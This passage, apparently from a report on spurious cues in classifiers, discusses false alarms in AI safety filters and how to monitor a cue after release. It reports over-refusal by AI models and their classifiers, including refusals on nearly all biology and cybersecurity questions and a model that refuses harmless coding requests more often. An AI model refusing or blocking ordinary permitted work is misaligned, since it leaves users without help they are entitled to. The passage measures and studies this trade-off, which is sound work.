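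Some apparent false alarms are errors in the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its filter sometimes flags text that mentions a sensitive subject without endorsing harm. But it also reports that a notable share of the "false" alarms were requests about covert poisoning, planned theft and similar subjects, which the benchmark had labelled safe.

Figures for filters in use are recent and rough. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, has classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one broad set of benchmarks, mostly on science questions. Another tester reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A commentator in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* puts the rate at about 5% for ordinary queries.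 The commentator accepts that avoiding misses takes priority, even though the vast majority of requests are not malicious. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and the filter stopped 5% of all requests, at most 2% of the stopped requests would be harmful.

Anthropic reports that the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. It chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. These safeguards are classifiers that are separate from the model's own judgement. Anthropic says Fable 5 itself very rarely refuses harmless requests about wellbeing, bias and other areas of its usage policy. The trade-off between blocking misuse and refusing harmless requests can also appear in a model's own judgement. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet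 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless ones more often.

None of these figures shows that single words trigger the classifiers. A refusal rate near 100% on biology questions looks more like a filter that reacts to the whole topic. To find out, we would need harmless and harmful requests on the same topic, each with and without the alarming words.

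### What to monitor after release

Three measurements would detect most changes in a cue. The table gives their values for the request example, with the confidence and accuracy of a classifier that uses only the word. The fourth column shows how often the word and the 85% prosodic signal indicate different labels.

| Change | Utterances with "please" | Average confidence | Word and voice disagree | Accuracy |
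|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 87.5% | 24% | 87.5% |
| Becomes rarer | 12.5% | 84% | 45% | 57.5% |
| Disappears | 0% | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| Reverses | 42.5% | 87.5% | 76% | 12.5% |
| Someone adds it to every non-request | 90% | 93% | 57% | 40% |

Cue frequency is the easiest measure to monitor because it needs no labels. Monitoring it detects three of the changes at once, but not the reversal. Average confidence doesn't detect the reversal either, and it rises when someone adds the cue word on purpose.

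**Disagreement between the two signals** rises in every case. If the voice is right a share q of the time, whether or not the word is misleading, and the two disagree in a share D of utterances, the accuracy of the word rule is

(q − D) / (2q − 1)

With q = 0.85 and D = 0.76, this gives about 13% and requires no new labels. The estimate depends on the voice being as accurate as before. A new microphone or a different group of speakers could also raise D, so if D rises, it's worth listening to recordings before concluding that the word is the cause.

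**Accuracy with and without the cue** is the conclusive test, but it requires people to label a sample. Labelling 200 utterances with "please" and 200 without it gives each accuracy a margin of error of at most 7 points. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 50 utterances with the word once it had become rare. The sample should include utterances on which the two signals agree, because both can be wrong together. For a safety filter, it should also include requests that the filter let through, because otherwise it will leave out the filter's misses.

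Labellers should not know which cue is being tested. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired questions. When its instructions mentioned the constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where the constraint no longer applied. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.
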